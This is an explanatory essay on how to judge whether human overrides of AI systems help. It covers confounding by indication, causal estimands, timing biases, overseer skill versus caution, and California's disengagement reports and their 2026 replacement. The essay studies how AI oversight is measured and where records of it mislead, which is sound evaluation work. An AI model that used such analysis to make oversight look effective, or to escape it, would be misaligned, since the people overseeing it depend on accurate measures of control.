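# Judging whether human overrides of AI help when people step in only in hard cases

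## Why records of human overrides mislead

Many AI systems work under an *overseer*, a person who can replace the AI's output or action with their own. An *override* is the overseer's decision to do so in a particular case, as when a doctor rejects the treatment a program recommends or a safety driver grabs the wheel of an automated car. A *deferral* happens when the system's own rule hands a case to a human, usually because a score has passed a cutoff.

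People who run or regulate such systems want to know whether overrides help, meaning whether the human did better than the AI would have done in the same case. Their records list the cases in which someone stepped in, those in which nobody did, and how each ended. But comparing the two groups mixes up the overseer's skill with the difficulty of the cases, because overseers mostly step in when a case already looks difficult, and difficult cases tend to end badly whoever handles them.

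A small accident in Houston shows the problem. In May 2026 a Tesla robotaxi stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help getting out. While a remote operator was guiding it, the car ran onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), this was the third crash Tesla had reported in which a remote operator caused the collision. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that the other two happened in Austin, with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. In one, the operator took over a car that would not move forward and drove it up a curb into a metal fence.

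Electrek observed that every remote intervention in a crash report had ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out interventions that ended safely. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators intervene, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of interventions end in a crash. Electrek concedes this, though it still concludes that such rescues go badly. Even knowing that share would not show whether the interventions helped, because each car was already in difficulty when the human took over. Without the intervention, the car might have stayed where it was, with no crash and no ride, or it might have tried again and hit something by itself.

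*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The paper argues that such figures do not prove the alerts are poor, though many people read them that way. In its example, a program recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization, for a 67-year-old with heart failure, and the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. One clinician might do this because the patient's potassium is too high, another because he has never started anyone on the drug and does not trust himself to do it. The log entry is the same for both. If 35 of 50 primary care doctors overrode the recommendation because they were unsure of their own skill, a system that learned from their overrides would stop giving good advice. The paper proposes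 a framework it has not yet tested, but the example shows that an override alone is weak evidence that the AI was wrong.

### Two results, only one of them visible

An evaluator needs to compare the results of human and AI decisions on the same case. Each case's two *potential outcomes* are $Y(1)$, the result if the human decides, and $Y(0)$, the result if the AI decides. Statisticians developed this idea to study the effects of treatments and policies, and *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI systems that defer to people.

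Let $Y$ be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct result. The effect of the override in one case is then $Y(1) - Y(0)$. A value of −1 means that the human prevented an error, +1 means that the human introduced one, and 0 means that it made no difference who decided. The record, however, contains only

$$Y = D \cdot Y(1) + (1 - D) \cdot Y(0),$$

where $D$ is 1 if the human decided and 0 if the AI did. Whenever $D$ is 1, the AI's result drops out of the formula, and whenever $D$ is 0, the human's result does. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. (The notation also assumes that a decision in one case leaves the other cases alone, which fails if an overseer who is busy rescuing one car misses trouble in the next.)

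With deferral, the cases that humans take differ by design from those the AI keeps, so averaging over many cases does not get around the gap. In the systems that Palomba and colleagues study, a score estimates whether the human is more likely than the model to be right, and every case above a threshold goes to the human. Overseers who choose when to step in make a similar selection using their own judgment, without recording a score.

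### Confounding by indication

Epidemiologists met this problem long ago in studies of drugs. The reason for giving a drug, its *indication*, is often an illness that makes a bad outcome more likely. Patients on the drug then fare worse than patients off it, and the drug looks harmful even if it helps. In *Assessment and Control for Confounding by Indication in Observational Studies*, Psaty, Koepsell and colleagues (1999) trace this *confounding by indication* to treatments that serve as markers for a condition that both triggers the treatment and raises the risk of the outcome under study.

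Their own data came from patients under treatment for high blood pressure, some of whom had suffered a first heart attack. Patients on beta-blockers alone had 1.26 times the heart-attack risk of patients on diuretics alone. But doctors also prescribe beta-blockers for angina, which is itself a major risk factor for heart attacks. The ratio was 1.00 among patients without cardiovascular disease and 1.83 among those with it. Psaty and colleagues thought it unlikely that the drug was causing the extra heart attacks in the second group, and that its use was more probably a sign of the disease.

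The same study also shows why this bias should not be assumed to explain a bad result. Commentators had argued that calcium channel blockers, another class of blood-pressure drug, looked dangerous only because angina patients took them. Psaty and colleagues therefore compared them with beta-blockers, which have the same indications. The ratio was 1.78 before adjustment and 1.57 after adjustment for cardiovascular disease and other risk factors, so confounding explained only a minor part of the difference. Anyone who attributes an overseer's bad record to hard cases should likewise estimate how much of it those cases explain.

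The bias seems to account for nearly all of the apparent harm from digoxin, an old heart drug. In 2015, Ziff and colleagues pooled 52 studies with 612,845 patients, as quoted in the review *Failure of current digoxin monitoring for toxicity*. In unadjusted comparisons, patients on digoxin died at 1.76 times the rate of patients in the control groups. The ratio was 1.61 after statistical adjustment, 1.18 in studies that matched patients with similar chances of getting the drug, and 0.99 in randomized trials, where chance decided who got it. The four kinds of study differed in their patients and doses, so confounding may not explain the whole drop. Still, doctors tend to give digoxin to patients with more severe symptoms and weaker hearts, and a later meta-analysis, *Cardiac glycosides in patients with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction*, excluded observational studies on the ground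 that adjustment cannot fully remove such differences.

For overrides, the overseer corresponds to the doctor and the difficulty of the case to the illness. Psaty and colleagues note that confounding is less likely when the outcome is an unintended effect of the treatment, such as an unexpected blood clot, than when it is the effect the doctor intended. Confounding is therefore more likely with overrides, because the overseer steps in to prevent the same errors and crashes that the evaluator counts. The data may also omit the reason for stepping in. Singh and colleagues give the example of a clinician who learns from a patient that they are not taking their prescribed medicine, which the chart does not record.

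Timing can make the bias extreme. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* presents a preliminary analysis of a Finnish cohort as a case of confounding by indication. In that analysis, men on diuretics died of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of non-users. The ratio was highest, at 3.17, in men who had taken low doses for a year or less before follow-up ended. If diuretics caused these deaths, the risk should rise with dose and duration. The pattern fits better with doctors prescribing diuretics to men who were already very ill.

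Driving records can also mislead when control changes in the last second before impact. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined sixteen crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had given up control on average less than one second before the first impact. Anyone who sorted those crashes by who held the controls at impact would blame the human for a situation that arose while Autopilot was in control. The drivers were still at fault for not stepping in, since where video existed, the scene would have been visible to them for an average of eight seconds. In a later analysis of 135 incidents, NHTSA found that 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. A driver who brakes half a second before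 impact has overridden the system and then crashed, but the override is hardly the cause of the crash.

US reporting rules partly guard against this. Carmakers must report any crash in which the automated system was active within the preceding 30 seconds, as The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* explains. This covers crashes after last-second handovers, but also a crash that a driver caused twenty seconds after a needless takeover. The fact that a crash was reported therefore doesn't establish whether the driver or the system made the worse decision.

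### The same log from good and bad overseers

An invented example shows the size of the problem. An AI system faces 10,000 cases, 9,000 easy and 1,000 hard. The AI and its human overseers both err in 2% of the easy cases, but in the hard cases the AI errs 40% of the time and the humans 25%. The humans can usually tell which cases are hard, and they step in on 900 of the hard cases and 100 of the easy ones.

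| Cases | Number | Errors if the human decides | Errors if the AI decides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overridden, easy | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Overridden, hard | 900 | 225 | 360 |
| **All overridden** | **1,000** | **227** | **362** |
| Left to the AI, easy | 8,900 | 178 | 178 |
| Left to the AI, hard | 100 | 25 | 40 |
| **All left to the AI** | **9,000** | **203** | **218** |

Overriding prevented 135 errors, since humans made 227 in the cases they took and the AI would have made 362. But of the four totals in bold, the log contains only the 227 errors in the overridden cases and the 218 in the rest. A manager who reads it finds an error rate of 22.7% where humans stepped in and 2.4% where they did not, and would naturally conclude that the overseers are doing serious harm.

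Now suppose the overseers are worse than the AI on hard cases and err in 55% of them, with everything else unchanged. They make 2 errors in the 100 easy cases and 495 in the 900 hard ones, 497 in all. The AI would still have made 362, so overriding now adds 135 errors, as many as it prevented before. The logged error rate is 49.7% for overridden cases and 2.4% for the rest, so the naive comparison makes overriding look harmful, as it did when the overseers were helping.

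The reason becomes clear if the observed gap is split in two:

$$\text{observed gap} = \underbrace{(\text{human} - \text{AI, in overridden cases})}_{\text{effect of overriding}} + \underbrace{(\text{AI in overridden cases} - \text{AI in the rest})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

With the good overseers, the gap of 20.3 percentage points is the sum of their effect on errors, −13.5, and the difference in difficulty, 33.8. With the bad ones, the gap of 47.3 is the sum of +13.5 and the same 33.8. The difference in difficulty doesn't change because it depends only on the AI and on which cases the overseers picked. It is also large enough to hide the effect that the manager cares about. To look better than the AI in the naive comparison, these overseers would have to err in fewer than about 2.5% of hard cases, which is nearly as low as their error rate in easy ones. Yet they do better than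 the AI if they err in fewer than 40% of hard cases. At any error rate between those two figures, overseers reduce errors but appear to increase them.

Without further information about the cases, the size of the gap doesn't show whether the overseers helped, even though it was larger when they did harm. The bad overseers' log shows 497 errors in the overridden cases and 218 in the rest. Suppose that, even among the hard cases, these overseers were good at spotting the ones the AI would get wrong, so that the AI would have erred in 80% of the 900 hard cases they took and 40% of the 100 they left. The log would be unchanged, but the AI would have made 722 errors in the overridden cases. The overseers made 497, so they would have prevented 225 errors. The same log can therefore come from overseers who add 135 errors or from overseers who prevent 225.

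### When the record flatters the overseer

Records can also be biased in the human's favor, most simply when someone counts each takeover as a prevented accident. The OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Test Rides Require Human Intervention After AI Driving Errors* (2025), an incident database entry, describes test rides in Austin during which human safety operators intervened three times "to prevent potential accidents." No accident occurred, and the summary doesn't estimate what would have happened if the operators had waited, though the description is easy to believe for one of the AI's errors, an attempt to enter a one-way street incorrectly. In July 2025, the month of the entry, a remote operator in the same city drove a robotaxi into a fence. A list of takeovers followed by no accident and a list of takeovers followed by a crash both leave out the takeovers needed for a fair count. A bare tally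 of disengagements (the switching off of a vehicle's autonomous mode, by the driver or by the system) also doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.

In the 10,000-case example, this way of counting credits the overseers with preventing 1,000 errors, although the AI would have decided 638 of those cases correctly. A more careful manager might credit only the takeovers that ended well, which gives 773 for the good overseers and 503 for the bad ones. The 503 would look like an achievement in an annual report, even though the bad overseers made 135 more errors than the AI would have made in the same cases.

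A comparison of error rates can also make overseers look better than they are, if they take the cases that were likely to end well anyway. A similar problem occurs in medicine. Doctors avoid giving aspirin to people who have already had a stomach bleed, so aspirin users start out with a lower risk of bleeding, and a raw comparison makes the drug look safer than it is. Suppose overseers take 1,000 easy cases and no hard ones, and carelessly err in 4% of them where the AI would have erred in 2%. They make 40 errors instead of 20. The AI, left with 8,000 easy cases and all 1,000 hard ones, makes 560 errors, a rate of 6.2%. The log shows a lower error rate for the humans, 4.0% against 6.2%, although they doubled the errors in the cases they took. Overseers could produce such a log just by stepping in where the answer seems obvious to them and leaving the puzzling cases to the AI.

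## Choosing the comparison to estimate

Even an evaluator who knew both potential outcomes of every case would have to choose which cases to average over and what to compare the overrides with. "Do overrides help?" can mean whether last year's overrides improved on the AI, whether overseers should step in more often, or whether a system does better with an overseer than without one. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) tells researchers to define the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before collecting data. A complete estimand specifies the population, the treatment, the comparator and the outcome.

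### Whether past overrides helped

The *effect on overridden cases* is the average difference between the human's result and the AI's result in the cases that overseers took:

$$\text{effect on overridden cases} = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid D = 1]$$

Here $E$ means an average, and the bar means "among cases where". For the good overseers in the 10,000-case example, this quantity was −13.5 percentage points. A hospital deciding whether to keep trusting its doctors' overrides needs to know this quantity.

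The same number determines how much the overrides changed the error rate of the whole system. Cases left to the AI end the same way with or without the overrides, so they cancel out:

$$E[Y] - E[Y(0)] = P(D = 1) \times E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid D = 1]$$

In the example, 10% times −13.5 points is −1.35 points, which is the difference between 445 errors and 580. Palomba and colleagues prove this identity for deferral and point out that evaluations usually report only the accuracy of the whole system. In their hate-speech data, humans were 1.9 points more accurate than the model when they decided every case. When they decided only the tenth of cases with the highest scores, they were 29.5 points more accurate than the model on those cases. Multiplying each figure by the share of cases deferred gives system gains of about 1.9 and 3.0 points. A small gain for the system can therefore come from rare but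 excellent overrides.

An average can also hide differences between groups. Palomba and colleagues found that deferral on chest X-rays raised accuracy for male patients by up to 26 points. The gains for female patients were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral did not benefit women, but this is too strong, because a modest benefit could go undetected in a small sample.

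### Whether to allow more overrides or fewer

A team that wants to widen or narrow the overseers' role needs the effect on *marginal cases*, those that a slightly different rule or a different overseer would have treated the other way. Zhou and Opacic (2022), in *Marginal Interventional Effects*, define the effect per additional case treated. With asterisks for values under the new policy, it is

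$$\frac{E[Y^*] - E[Y]}{E[D^*] - E[D]}$$

and the marginal effect is the value this ratio approaches as the change in policy shrinks to nothing. In their example, an outreach program brings new students to college. If those students gain more from college than the average student does, the average understates what the program achieves. With overrides, the error probably runs the other way, because sensible overseers take the most promising cases first.

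Suppose each error in the 10,000-case example costs \$100 and each override costs \$5 in overseer time. The 1,000 past overrides cost \$5,000 and saved \$13,500. Management is considering 1,000 more. Only 100 hard cases remain, so the other 900 would be easy ones, in which humans and the AI err equally often. The extra overrides would prevent 15 errors, lowering the error rate in those cases by 1.5 percentage points. They would save \$1,500 but cost \$5,000, so they would not be worth the money, even though the past overrides were. The overseers could also drop the 100 easy cases they already take, which cost \$500 and prevent no errors.

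The conflict is sharper in simulated data from Palomba and colleagues. When the AI kept 20% of the cases, deferring the rest to humans improved average accuracy on those deferred cases. But humans were 35.6 points less accurate than the AI on cases at the cutoff, so the system was deferring too much. When the AI kept 60%, humans were 48.5 points more accurate at the cutoff, so the system was deferring too little. Accuracy peaked between those settings, where the difference at the cutoff was close to zero.

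The policy determines which cases are marginal. Requiring every overseer to step in 5% more often adds different cases than sending them everything the AI is unsure about. Some policies also swap cases without changing their number. If training led the overseers to exchange their 100 easy cases for the 100 remaining hard ones, they would prevent 15 more errors with the same number of overrides. The ratio's denominator would then be zero, and the evaluator would have to compare total errors instead.

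### Whether to have an overseer at all

An overseer's presence can affect cases that nobody overrides. Let $Y^N$ be the result a case would have had if the organization had employed no overseer. The effect of the whole arrangement on errors is then

$$E[Y] - E[Y^N] = \underbrace{P(D=1) \times E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid D=1]}_{\text{effect of the overrides}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) - Y^N]}_{\text{change in the AI's own results}}$$

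An evaluator has to add wages and delay to this, in money or another common unit. The guidelines on randomized trials similarly distinguish the effect of offering people an AI system, which some will never use, from the effect on those who use it.

Zhou and Opacic's method assumes that a policy does not change the potential outcomes, which would make the last term zero. This assumption may not hold for oversight. In the theoretical model that Athey, Bryan and Gans present in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an organization that wants effort from its human decision-maker invests less in the reliability of its AI. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that oversight rules give officials a false sense of security and let agencies adopt flawed algorithms. Suppose that without overseers, the company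 in the 10,000-case example would have improved its AI and removed 200 of the 580 errors. It would then have had 380 errors, compared with 445 with overseers, even though their overrides prevented 135.

The effect on overridden cases also leaves out cases where people should have overridden the AI but didn't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before acting. Partway through, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. All 143 overrides were right, so the effect on overridden cases was as good as it could be, even though 910 testers approved the command. The testers may have been less careful than they would be on their own projects, but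 in ordinary use people still approve 97% of permission requests.

Answering the requests also takes time. Anthropic reports that business users who let an automated reviewer do it submit about 25% more code changes, though people who choose that mode may be more productive anyway.

Other problems arise at the handover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from an automated car. Mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds in manufacturers' reports and 2.72 seconds across published studies, and some drivers needed far longer. At 108 km/h, a car travels about 80 meters in 2.72 seconds. Takeovers are worse when drivers get too little warning, and also when they get far too much, because they may treat an early request as a false alarm.

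The human's own performance can also depend on the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) found that recruiters with a better AI judged job applications less accurately than recruiters with a worse one. An estimate made with one version of the AI may therefore not hold for the next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. If this is right, a trial of a few weeks would overstate what overseers can do after a few years.

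### What would have happened instead

So far $Y(0)$ has meant the outcome if the AI carries on, but an override can also be compared with other alternatives, such as stopping the car. In a hypothetical example, remote operators take over 1,000 stuck robotaxis and hit something in 30 cases. The AI would have hit something in 80 cases if it had kept trying, and in 5 if it had parked and waited for staff. The operators therefore prevent 50 collisions compared with letting the AI keep trying, but add 25 compared with parking, although parked cars strand passengers and block roads. A company that already has a safe way to stop its cars should compare overrides with stopping.

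Stopping is a serious option in driving research. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two studies in which drivers in some situations could hardly regain stable control. Both recommended that the car stop by itself in such situations instead of asking the driver to take over.

The alternative can also be another human, as when a company compares two operators to decide whom to assign. That comparison cannot show whether either operator does better than the AI. When an AI gives advice, there are more arrangements to compare. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) evaluates judges alone, judges who see a recommendation, and the recommendation alone.

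### When to start counting

Epidemiologists call the moment when a study starts counting outcomes *time zero*. In a well-run randomized trial, patients become eligible, receive their assignment and enter follow-up at almost the same moment. Researchers who work from records must choose time zero afterwards, and they often choose badly. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 drug studies in which more than 75% had an avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

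The main danger in comparing overrides is sorting cases by what happened later. Suppose 2,000 cars request help, and a company assigns operators to half of them at random. The operators need 20 seconds to connect. In each group, 20 cars crash during those 20 seconds, and 5% of the remaining 980 crash afterwards, whoever is driving. Each group has 69 crashes, so the operators make no difference. But an analyst who sorts the cars by whether an operator ever took over finds 49 crashes among the 980 cars with a takeover (5.0%) and 89 among the other 1,020 (8.7%). The operators seem to have made driving much safer because every car they took over had already survived the first 20 seconds.

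Epidemiologists call that stretch *immortal time*, and it can change a study's conclusion. Hansford and colleagues describe an analysis of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which treated patients appeared to have 0.56 times the hazard of the others, a large benefit. When the researchers aligned time zero as in a trial, the hazard ratio was 1.12, with a confidence interval that included no effect.

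In the car example, the count of harms should start at the signal for help, so that the operators' results include the 20 seconds of delay. For drivers who brake just before impact, it should start when a hazard becomes visible. The count must also continue long enough to include later harm, such as a second collision after the operator disconnects.

### Several interventions in one task

An agent that handles a customer's order may take a dozen steps, and an overseer could step in at any of them. The effect of an intervention then depends on what overseers do later. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, write it as

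$$b(h;\pi) = E[Y_t(1;\pi) - Y_t(0;\pi) \mid H_t = h]$$

where $h$ is everything recorded up to step $t$ and $\pi$ is the rule for intervening at later steps. They define the gain from a standing rule separately, as the difference in average results between following it throughout and never intervening.

Suppose an agent looks up an order and then cancels it, and in 20% of tasks it picks the wrong order. A reviewer would catch the mistake at either step. Reviewing the lookup prevents 20 errors per 100 tasks if nobody reviews the cancellations, 10 if someone reviews a random half of them, and none if someone reviews them all. Reviewing only the cancellation also prevents 20, and so does reviewing both steps. Adding the two separate effects would give 40 prevented errors per 100 tasks, although only 20 errors occur.

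Sawarni and colleagues tested such reviews with a stronger AI model as the reviewer, so their figures do not measure human skill. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing calls in the time and calculations category raised the agent's score by 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero. Reviewing only the calls that built a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). Timestamps are therefore a promising place to intervene, but the researchers tested 49 groups of actions and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so a few such results could be due to chance.

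### Skill and preference

Two overseers who judge risk equally well can still override at very different rates if one tolerates less risk. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) models doctors who prescribe antibiotics and separates their skill, meaning how precisely they read a patient's condition, from the payoffs they attach to each outcome.

Imagine a coding agent that proposes 1,000 commands, 50 of them dangerous. Two overseers find the same commands alarming:

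| Alarm | Commands | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Moderate | 160 | 20 | 140 |
| Weak or none | 810 | 10 | 800 |

The relaxed overseer blocks only commands that cause strong alarm, while the cautious one also blocks those that cause moderate alarm. In this example, running a dangerous command costs \$1,000 and blocking a safe one costs \$20.

| Who decides | Commands blocked | Errors | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
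|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 0 | 50 | 95% | \$50,000 |
| Relaxed overseer | 30 | 40 | 96% | \$30,200 |
| Cautious overseer | 190 | 160 | 84% | \$13,000 |

The cautious overseer is the worst of the three by accuracy, doing more harm than good, but the best by cost. The effect on overridden cases also changes sign, because the cautious overseer's blocks add 58 errors per 100 overrides but save about \$195 each.

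Even when measured in dollars, that effect can mislead anyone who uses it to rank the two overseers. The relaxed overseer saves \$660 per override by overriding only in the clearest cases. But the 160 extra commands that the cautious overseer blocks save another \$17,200, or about \$108 each, so they are worth blocking.

A formula from McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, explains the reversal. Applied to this example, it says to block a command when the probability of danger exceeds

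$$\frac{\text{cost of a needless block}}{\text{cost of a needless block} + \text{cost of a missed danger}} = \frac{20}{20 + 1{,}000} \approx 2\%$$

Commands that cause moderate alarm are dangerous 12.5% of the time, well above that threshold, compared with about 1.2% for commands that cause little or no alarm. Accuracy counts both errors equally, which puts the threshold at 50% and gives the relaxed overseer the better score.

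Medical data show a similar problem with accuracy. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed 63% of cases correctly on their own and 53% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. When the system withheld its unreliable predictions, they got 62% right, almost as many as on their own, but they missed more patients who had the condition. Whether withholding the predictions helped depends on how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm.

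An evaluator can compare skill by holding the number of overrides fixed. Blocking 190 commands at random would catch nine or ten dangerous ones, while the cautious overseer catches 40. Asking overseers to rate the risk of every case, including those they leave alone, gives even more information.

McLaughlin and Spiess allow for a decision-maker whose aims differ from the designer's. An overseer who takes the blame for every accident but none for delays has a reason to block too much. If a dangerous command really cost only \$50, the cautious overseer's blocks would prevent \$2,000 of damage and waste \$3,000 of work. Training this overseer to spot dangerous commands would do little to reduce the excess blocking, since they already spot them as well as the relaxed overseer does. The designer would do better to say how much risk is acceptable and to stop punishing overseers for accidents within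 that limit.

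## What self-driving disengagement records can show

For more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements. Journalists and campaigners compared the companies by miles per disengagement. Like any count of takeovers alone, this ratio doesn't show how the cars would have fared without the takeovers.

### What counted as a disengagement

The state's rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, counted a switch out of autonomous mode when the technology had failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, a switch counted when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it. Companies filed annual reports that described the cause of each disengagement in plain language, gave the type of road, and stated whether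 the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. Knowing who initiated each disengagement makes it possible to separate overrides from deferrals, which the published totals add together.

The words "safe operation requires" left a lot to judgment. A driver who takes over because a cyclist is wobbling usually can't know whether safety required it. The Robot Report noted that each company had to determine for itself what a disengagement was, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called the statistic messy because different teams reported different things. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later described its own rule more broadly than the rule's text did, saying in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Two companies could therefore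 have counted disengagements differently in good faith.

Holders of testing permits had to report disengagements, whether or not their cars had a driver. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) explains that the reports excluded private roads, other states, simulation, and anything below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale. The reports therefore left out driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which need constant human supervision. Tesla publishes its own safety data on such systems, but Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter to the federal regulator that the company receives no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications.

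The reports also left out deployed fleets, which have a permit to operate outside a testing program. Waymo, which runs the largest of these in California, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Because the reports covered only cars still being tested, they missed most of the autonomous driving that the public encountered.

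### The figures for 2025

Between December 2024 and November 2025, companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California, 4.192 million of them without a driver. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a statement by an advocacy group, gives figures for three companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
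| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The miles are probably only those driven by cars with a test driver, since adding the 4.192 million driverless miles gives 8.9 million, close to the state total.

Zoox's figure is 94 times Nuro's, a gap too large for chance to explain. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but if they occurred independently, they are compatible with a true figure of roughly 39,000 to 99,000 miles, still well above Waymo's. The fleets differed in some real way, though the table doesn't show how. The California DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies."

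Consumer Watchdog made the comparison anyway and called Nuro's technology unproven. It also noted that Nuro had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement the year before. A threefold drop within one company deserves an explanation, but any of worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers would produce it.

### A safer car with a worse rate

Suppose companies A and B each test a car for 100,000 miles, A mostly in the suburbs and B mostly downtown. On the same kind of road, B's car makes half as many dangerous mistakes per mile as A's. Every dangerous mistake leads to a crash unless the test driver takes over. At first, the drivers catch all of them and never take over at any other time.

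| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous mistakes per 10,000 suburban miles | 4 | 2 |
| Dangerous mistakes per 10,000 downtown miles | 40 | 20 |
| Suburban miles driven | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Downtown miles driven | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| **Disengagements** | **76** | **182** |
| **Miles per disengagement** | **1,316** | **549** |

Company B's car is safer on every street, yet its takeover figure is far worse. If the companies swapped routes, A's car would need 364 takeovers and B's would need 38.

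Suppose B tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure. They make two needless takeovers for every necessary one, 546 in all, and the figure falls to 183 miles. The software is the same, and the drivers prevent the same 182 crashes. B could report all 546 takeovers, or it could review them, perhaps by simulating what the car would have done next, conclude that safety required only 182, and report 549 miles again.

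If B's drivers instead stop paying attention and catch only half of the dangerous mistakes, the company records 91 disengagements and 91 crashes. Its miles per disengagement double to 1,099, even though its drivers prevent half as many crashes. So miles per disengagement is no better for ranking drivers than for ranking software.

Companies choose the streets where they test. In an early round of disengagement reports, one company, quoted by The Robot Report, defended its choice of test area by saying its cars improved faster there. A company that reasons this way accepts a worse disengagement figure in exchange for faster learning.

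Waymo's record also gives reason to doubt that miles per disengagement tracks software quality. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise. By 2025 Waymo's figure was about a third lower, although the company was by then providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. Its software had probably not become worse. More likely, the test drivers were spending their time on harder or newer tasks, though the totals cannot confirm this.

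Cruise's disengagement rate nearly matched Waymo's in 2020. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver had knocked the person into its path. The DMV revoked Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never got it back. One crash is weak evidence about a whole fleet, but the similar disengagement rates did not predict how differently the two companies would fare.

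### The rules of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, California adopted new rules that end disengagement reporting. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces the section on disengagements with one on system failures. The old reports covered December to November and were due on January 1, so the set released in February 2026 appears to be the last. The new monthly reports started only on August 26, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), though crash reports were due from the first day. For about four months, then, the state seems to have required no count of takeovers, whether as disengagements or as system failures.

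The DMV explained in the California DMV statement that it had accepted companies' argument that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons and have a weaker link to safety than other measures. An earlier bill from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, *CA AB3061*, would instead have extended disengagement reporting to deployed cars.

Companies must now report miles, crashes and three other kinds of event:

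| Event | What triggers a report | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver; deployed Level 3 cars |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and someone has to drive or retrieve it | Driverless tests; deployed Level 4 and 5 cars |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Tests with or without a driver |

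Some of this is a clear improvement. Deployed fleets have to file reports, and they file more than once a year. A driver who switches off the system at the end of a shift no longer adds to the count. Companies must report a system failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have caused no harm. In braking reports, they must also state what the system identified as the reason for braking. One option is "no recognized object", which should expose cars that brake for nothing.

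For judging overrides, however, the new data are in one respect worse than the old. Suppose software that is working normally misjudges a cyclist's speed and the driver grabs the wheel. The company again decides, at least at first, whether this counts as a malfunction. If it does not, the takeover is left out of the public record. The DMV wants to exclude "conservative safety practices," which makes sense for tracking equipment but not for assessing drivers, because an evaluator needs data on both necessary and unnecessary takeovers.

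Differences in difficulty also remain, because companies must give the coordinates of each failure and immobilization to four decimal places but report their miles only as totals. In the example above, the state could learn that 180 of B's 182 takeovers happened downtown, but not that B drove 90% of its miles there. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA (2025), had asked for miles by county and large city so that people could compare like with like, but the final rules do not require that breakdown.

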